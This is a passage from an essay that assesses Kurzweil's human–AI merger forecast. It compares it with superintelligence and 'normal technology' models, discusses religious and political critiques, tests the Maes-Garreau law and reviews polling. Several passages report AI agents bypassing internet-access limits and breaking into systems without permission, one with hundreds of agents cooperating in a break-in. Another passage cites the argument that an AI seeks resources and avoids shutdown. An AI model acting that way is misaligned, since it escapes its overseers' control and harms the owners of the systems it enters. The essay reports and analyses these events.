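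Kurzweil also said in the interview that all the major companies put more effort into making AI safe than into new advances. Kurzweil gave no figures, and PC Gamer's writer did not believe him. If Kurzweil is right, that effort still did not prevent the incidents of 2026.

### Whether anyone steers the curve

Kurzweil has long treated technological progress as unstoppable. In January 2020 he compared ethical debates to stones in a stream, which the water runs around, and said that no technology had been "held up for one week by any of these debates". The remark appears in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*.

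In August 2026, AI companies delayed their own work for longer than that. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

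Kurzweil could answer that accidents, rather than debate, caused these pauses, but debate quickly followed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the pace needed managing. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

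Companies have shown that they can stop when they choose to, but so far the pauses have been too short to affect the trend much. If the task length that METR measures doubles every four months, a two-week pause leaves it about 8 per cent shorter than it would have been. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about the same rate as since 2024.

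People can also choose to speed up the growth that Kurzweil's curve describes. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Kurzweil's equations include growing investment but treat it as a function of the date, whereas in practice boards of directors approve it each year and could approve less.

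Fisher and Severini call Kurzweil's position "strong transformationalism" because he considers an AI-driven transformation certain, while others consider it only likely. They argue that to justify this position, he would have to show that intelligence can exist outside biology, that people could recognise it, that history keeps to the same pattern over very long periods, and that exponential growth will continue. They describe the last point as a race between innovations and bottlenecks. Progress accelerates if innovations win, stays steady if the two keep pace, and stagnates if bottlenecks win.

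One of their examples supports the case for bottlenecks. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the world must double its research effort in that time to keep progress steady. AI might supply the extra effort. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its software, although code is only one input to research.

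Their most important criticism is that if companies and governments are convinced someone will build AGI, each has a reason to build it first, and the resulting race brings AGI about. Anthropic provided an example in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

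Some of the doubts Fisher and Severini cite look weaker now than when their paper appeared in January 2025. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, argued that AI that learns from human behaviour will not do better than people. But systems that also practise on problems a computer can mark are not limited to imitation, and the FrontierMath scores show how much they can gain from this practice.

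### Two rival models

Other writers expect advanced AI to develop without joining human minds. In the model of a separate superintelligence, which descends from Good's intelligence explosion, machines become far more capable than people and pursue their own aims. Besides the routes to a sudden jump that Tallinn described, Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that AGIs could use fast computers to design still faster ones. Even an AI indifferent to people could push them aside, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off.

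In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to remain a tool, and more and more human work to consist of controlling it. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. AI methods may improve quickly, they argue, but firms still have to build products, and people have to learn to use and trust them. Safety rules slow adoption further in fields such as medicine.

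| What happened by late 2026 | Merger | Separate superintelligence | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers built capable AI without copying the brain | Poor fit | Good fit | Good fit |
| AI improved much faster than brain interfaces | Poor fit | Good fit | Good fit, since medical devices need long trials |
| Agents broke into systems they had no permission to enter | Poor fit | Good fit | Partial fit, as a fault that engineers can correct |
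| Companies stopped the agents and paused training | Poor fit | Partial fit, since these systems were not superintelligent | Good fit |
| Most firms gained little profit from AI | Poor fit | Poor fit | Good fit |
| People still guided AI through long tasks | Good fit, in the loose sense of merging | Partial fit | Good fit |

The scenario of a separate superintelligence fits the behavior of AI agents better than the merger scenario does. Writers in this tradition predicted that capable systems would seek access and resources that nobody had granted them, and some systems have done so in tests. The scenario fits the pace of progress less well. Good's strong version implies a sudden acceleration, but Epoch's index has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024, and several companies have stayed close together at the front. A sudden acceleration may still come, particularly if AI takes over more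 AI research.

Narayanan and Kapoor's model best explains the slow economic effects. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey reported that 40 per cent of large firms were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of firms that saw any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent. Mert Demirer and colleagues found that AI raised programmers' activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. The model is less able to explain hundreds of agents cooperating in a break-in, which no earlier tool could have done. It also becomes weaker if AI learns to redesign firms and products, because that work is what slows adoption.

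The merger scenario explains better than either rival how readily people treat a machine as part of themselves. Neuralink's patients stop thinking about their hands within minutes, and millions of people now draft their thoughts with a chatbot. But a chatbot runs in a distant data centre under a company's control. If the company switches it off, the user loses a service but keeps the same mind and lifespan.

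## Why the scenarios appeal, and to whom

The merger scenario fits the evidence less well than its rivals, but it has kept a large following for decades. Some critics think it appeals because it offers the comforts of religion, or because the people who predict it don't want to die. Others look at who would gain power or money from it.

### Religion in technical form

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci gave the best-known religious reading of these scenarios. In early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, such as the Book of Revelation, God is about to defeat evil and establish a new kingdom. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three features of this tradition: people feel alienated in the world, they long for a heavenly new one, and they expect purified bodies to live in it. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traced these features and other parallels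 through the books of Moravec and Kurzweil.

| Apocalyptic belief | Counterpart in Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| Evil makes good people suffer | A slow, forgetful and mortal body holds the mind back |
| God has fixed the outcome, and it is near | Evolution leads inevitably to superior machines, within decades |
| A new kingdom replaces the old world | Minds move into cyberspace |
| People receive glorified bodies | Uploads receive robotic or virtual bodies |
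| The dead rise | Computers simulate dead people so closely that the copies count as the originals |

The last parallel is personal for Kurzweil. His father, a musician, died in 1970, and Kurzweil has kept his papers in the hope of recreating him. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) finds the same dream among the two men's successors, who promise that technology will repair a broken world and free the mind from a mortal body.

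The parallel with apocalyptic religion is only partial, because apocalyptic writers expected God to judge people, while uploading has no moral requirement. Geraci also notes that the roboticist Kevin Warwick, whom he places in the same group, wants people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains. That is closer to merger than to a heavenly new world, so the religious reading fits uploading best.

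The American essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn studied at a Bible college and later lost her Christian faith. In *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021), she describes how Kurzweil's work then attracted her. Fisher and Severini credit her with finding strong echoes of the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin in that work, and possibly a direct historical link to him. Teilhard thought evolution was drawing all minds together towards a final union with God, which he called the Omega Point. His friend Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's main book.

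Patternism has an even older parallel. In the third century, the theologian Origen compared the body to a river because its matter is always changing while its form persists, and he argued that God would restore the form. Kurzweil makes much the same point with his image of the pattern in a stream.

The German scholar of religion Oliver Krüger also traces the scenarios to secular sources in *Virtual Immortality* (2021), including the Enlightenment's faith in progress and theories of evolution. He draws on "Promethean shame", the philosopher Günther Anders's term for people's feeling of inferiority to the perfect, durable machines they make. Such shame explains Moravec's contempt for protein better than a hope of resurrection does. Krüger points out the religious parallels but does not call the movement a religion.

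Geraci's comparison with Japan supports the view that culture shapes these hopes. In the Shinto tradition, spiritual power can reside in trees, rocks and manufactured objects. When industrial robots were new, Shinto priests often held ceremonies to welcome them into factories. People who already accept robots as partners have less reason to see them as a way to escape the body.

### Kurzweil's answer and the limits of the charge

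Kurzweil openly uses religious language. He has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion. When the makers of a 2011 documentary asked him whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." But in *The Singularity Is Near* he insisted that his outlook rested on understanding, not faith, because he had reached it by studying trends in technology. He also criticized traditional religion, arguing that it had long persuaded people to see the tragedy of death as a good thing.

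Brennan writes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. If working together for a better world makes a community a religion, Brennan has no objection to religion.

The forecast could be right even though it resembles religious belief and people want it to come true. People longed to fly for thousands of years before engineers built aeroplanes. Geraci accepts this, and says his reading matters whether or not the predictions are accurate, because religious hopes influence which research people fund. A commenter on Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* complained that people choose the comparison to get the answer they expect when they group superhuman AI with the Rapture, in which believers rise to heaven, instead of with space travel or neuroscience.

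A strong motive affects how far to trust a forecaster's word. Suppose someone who longs for an event has a 90% chance of announcing that it is near, whether or not it is. The announcement would carry no information, and a listener would have to rely on the evidence alone. Anyone can check the evidence on computing per dollar. But Kurzweil's choice of a billionfold threshold for the Singularity rests on his own judgement, so his hopes are a good reason for caution there.

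### Whether forecasters time it to save themselves

If the wish to survive drives these predictions, forecasters might expect the technology to arrive within their own lifetimes. Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, proposed a law that most favourable predictions about future technology follow this pattern. He named it after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

Maes noticed that some of her male colleagues expected to upload their minds. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of uploading and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. But she never wrote up the talk or kept the data, so nobody can check how she chose the predictions. When Kelly collected predictions of the Singularity, about half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming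 everyone would live to 100.

There are really two claims here. The weak one is that forecasters expect to live to see the event. The strong one, which is more suspicious, is that they place it just before they would otherwise die. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the strong claim:

1. They started with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950.
2. They kept the 95 that gave a timeline for human-level AI and reduced each to a single date, using the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range.
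3. For 55 of these, they could estimate when the forecaster would die.
4. They subtracted one date from the other and counted how many predictions fell within five years of the expected death, on either side.

Only 12 of the 55 predictions (22 per cent) fell in that window. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after the expected deaths, about 18 per cent would have fallen there by chance.

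| Claim | Predictions | How many fitted |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives within five years of the forecaster's death (first analysis) | 37 | 6 (16 per cent) |
| AI arrives within five years of the forecaster's death (published analysis) | 55 | 12 (22 per cent) |
| AI arrives at any time before the forecaster turns 80 | 65 | 31 (48 per cent) |
| The same, counting only each person's earliest prediction | 46 | 19 (41 per cent) |

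The last two rows, from Armstrong's post, also count against the weak claim, since more than half the predictions put AI after the forecaster's death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports another test, on a version of the same data. If everyone expected AI in the year of their own death, a 30-year-old would expect it in about fifty years and a 70-year-old in about ten, so the correlation between age and predicted waiting time would be close to −1. The actual correlation was practically zero (−0.017).

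Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of 62 predictions by experts, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 by non-experts. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* later found that some people were in the wrong group, which makes the comparison between experts and non-experts unreliable. The test of the Maes-Garreau law does not use these groups.

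These results indicate that most AI forecasters do not predict AI will arrive just in time to save them, but they do not rule out a similar bias among people who predict longer lives. As AI Impacts points out, human-level AI would not by itself save anyone, whereas uploading would, so wishful thinking should show up more strongly in predictions of uploading. Nobody has repeated Maes's comparison with data that others can check.

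One of Kurzweil's own dates seems to fit the law. In 2016, when he was 68, he was predicting longevity escape velocity for about 2029. An American man of his age could then expect to live to about 84, which Kurzweil will reach in 2032. His earlier date of 2011 does not fit, because it fell some fifteen years before he could expect to die, and neither does 2045, when he would be 97. Three dates from one man cannot establish a bias, but they are a reason to examine his medical forecasts more closely than his computing ones.

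### The political critique

Other critics are more concerned with how these beliefs affect everyone else than with whether the believers are sincere. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the most widely discussed version of this case in a 2024 paper. Torres once shared many of the views the two now attack. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven outlooks that they consider one bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of the first four look forward to enhanced or superhuman minds, often spread through space. The other three are movements for clearer reasoning, doing good efficiently and giving weight to the distant future.

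Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build AGI grew out of Anglo-American eugenics. Eugenicists of the first wave, in the early twentieth century, tried to improve the population by controlling who had children, in some places through forced sterilisation. Those of the second wave, late in the century, hoped to do so through genetic technology and parents' choices. Huxley was both president of the British Eugenics Society and an early champion of transhumanism, which links the two movements. Gebru and Torres claim that racism, contempt for disabled people and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread among people building AGI, and that their systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They recommend building AI for defined tasks, because engineers can test whether such a system is safe, but nobody can fully test one meant to do everything.

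The eugenic ancestry is real, but it bears more on selecting embryos than on merging with machines. Moravec and Kurzweil both rejected genetic engineering as a way to keep up with machines. The critique is stronger against their habit of ranking beings by intelligence, which they do share with the eugenicists. Someone who regards an unenhanced human as a second-rate machine may care less about what happens to people who stay that way.

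Access is a more practical worry. Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2016 that the richest 1 per cent of American men live almost 15 years longer than the poorest 1 per cent, even without any treatment for ageing. Kurzweil usually answers that new technology is expensive only while it works badly, citing mobile phones. This is plausible for a pill, since most drugs become cheap after their patents expire, but less so for brain surgery. Delay would also matter far more than it did with phones. De Grey calculated that small differences in age would lead to large differences in lifespan, and if so, a ten-year wait for the price to fall would too.

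Critics also say that talk of immortality and superintelligence distracts from present harm. According to TIME, Gebru's research institute studies the technology industry's reliance on poorly paid workers, many of them in poorer countries, whose role is easy to overlook if people imagine that AI runs without human labor. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker argues more broadly that technology billionaires hold an ideology of salvation through technology, which treats social problems as engineering problems and makes the growth of their own companies look like a moral duty. He also thinks most of the futures they promise are scientifically implausible.

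Some evidence goes against the claim about attention. In experiments reported in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI destroying humanity made people worry more about that, but no less about bias or misinformation. However, the experiments tested warnings instead of promises of long life, and they did not measure where investors put their money, which is the larger part of Becker's complaint.

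### How transhumanists reply

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh defended a left-wing futurism on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025). In an earlier essay, they had called the attack on TESCREAL a conspiracy theory that lumps together people who disagree with one another. Hughes has long argued that governments should make enhancement safe and available to everyone. He accepts the worry about access but concludes that the public should pay for the technology instead of opposing it.

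Brennan argues that people whom Torres and Gebru place in the TESCREAL bundle disagree with each other. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it causes deaths. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to enhance anyone. Brennan grants that the label identifies shared assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange, but compares them to the belief in elections that a medieval peasant would notice Republicans and Democrats share.

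The movements do overlap, so "conspiracy theory" is too strong. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later became one of the leading writers on AI risk and longtermism. But shared membership does not make every member responsible for every belief.

Brennan also argues that the real dispute is about facts. Whether people worry more about AI than about climate change naturally depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone within thirty years. Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation, which Brennan thinks would be far more harmful than anything the supposed bundle has done. For most of history only about half of children lived to 15, and many premature babies now survive only because of machines. This is a strong reply to a general attack on technology, but it doesn't apply to the narrower proposal to build AI for defined tasks, which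 would not affect ventilators or new medicines.

### Who profits

Krüger writes that the future has proved to be an "inexhaustible and very profitable resource". Several people and companies that develop AI also have a stake in longer life or in brain interfaces.

| Who | Role in AI | Stake in longevity or interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which hopes to add ten healthy years to life; co-founded Merge Labs |
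| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI | Founded Neuralink |
| Google | Develops the Gemini models | Set up Calico, a company that studies ageing, in 2013 |
| Ray Kurzweil | Researcher at Google | Advises Subsense; co-founded a business that sold longevity supplements |

OpenAI, which Altman runs, was reportedly the largest investor in the first funding round of Merge Labs, which he helped to found. OpenAI's directors therefore have to judge whether an investment in their own chief executive's project is a good one. The two companies also plan to work together on AI models for the research.

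The investment gives OpenAI a financial interest in people accepting Altman's argument for merging. If Merge Labs succeeds, OpenAI will profit both from the AI that people fear falling behind and from the device that is supposed to help them keep up. OpenAI might also supply the software that interprets a user's brain signals, in which case the user would depend on one company for both the AI and the software that connects them to it.

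None of this shows that Altman is insincere. He published *The Merge* more than eight years before Merge Labs announced its funding, so he held the belief before he had the business. The interface also appears to be a minor investment for the industry, since the whole funding round is about one three-thousandth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. If the industry's leaders thought people urgently had to merge to stay safe, they would presumably spend more on it.

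### What the public wants

Minsky's audiences told him that lives were already long enough, and formal surveys have since found similar reluctance. The Pew Research Center in the United States has polled people about longer lives and brain implants.

| When Pew asked | American adults | What it offered | Would want it | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March and April 2013 | 2,012 | Treatments that let people live to at least 120 | 38 per cent | 56 per cent |
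| March 2016 | 4,726 | A brain chip to improve concentration and thinking | 32 per cent | 66 per cent |
| November 2021 | 10,260 | A brain chip to process information faster and more accurately | 20 per cent | 78 per cent |

The two questions about chips were worded differently, so the fall from 32 to 20 per cent may not reflect a change in opinion. All three surveys are several years old and cover only one country. Most respondents to the last one had not yet used a modern chatbot.

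In the 2013 survey, the median ideal lifespan was 90 years, about eleven years more than US life expectancy at the time. Two thirds of respondents thought that only rich people would get life-extending treatments, a concern critics share. But Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely than white respondents to want the treatments, so the appeal of a longer life reaches well beyond the wealthy white men who most often promote it.

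People's answers also depend on how healthy they expect to be in the extra years. In a 2016 study of about 1,000 Americans by Yaniv Donner and colleagues, more than 70 per cent wanted to live to 120 or beyond if they were guaranteed good health, and noticeably fewer did without that guarantee. Many people who turn down a longer life may be picturing extra decades of frailty rather than the healthy ones Kurzweil describes.

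Public support for implants depends on their purpose. In 2021 only 13 per cent of Americans thought widespread use of chips for faster thinking would be good for society, but 77 per cent favoured using them to help paralysed people move, and 64 per cent to treat age-related mental decline.
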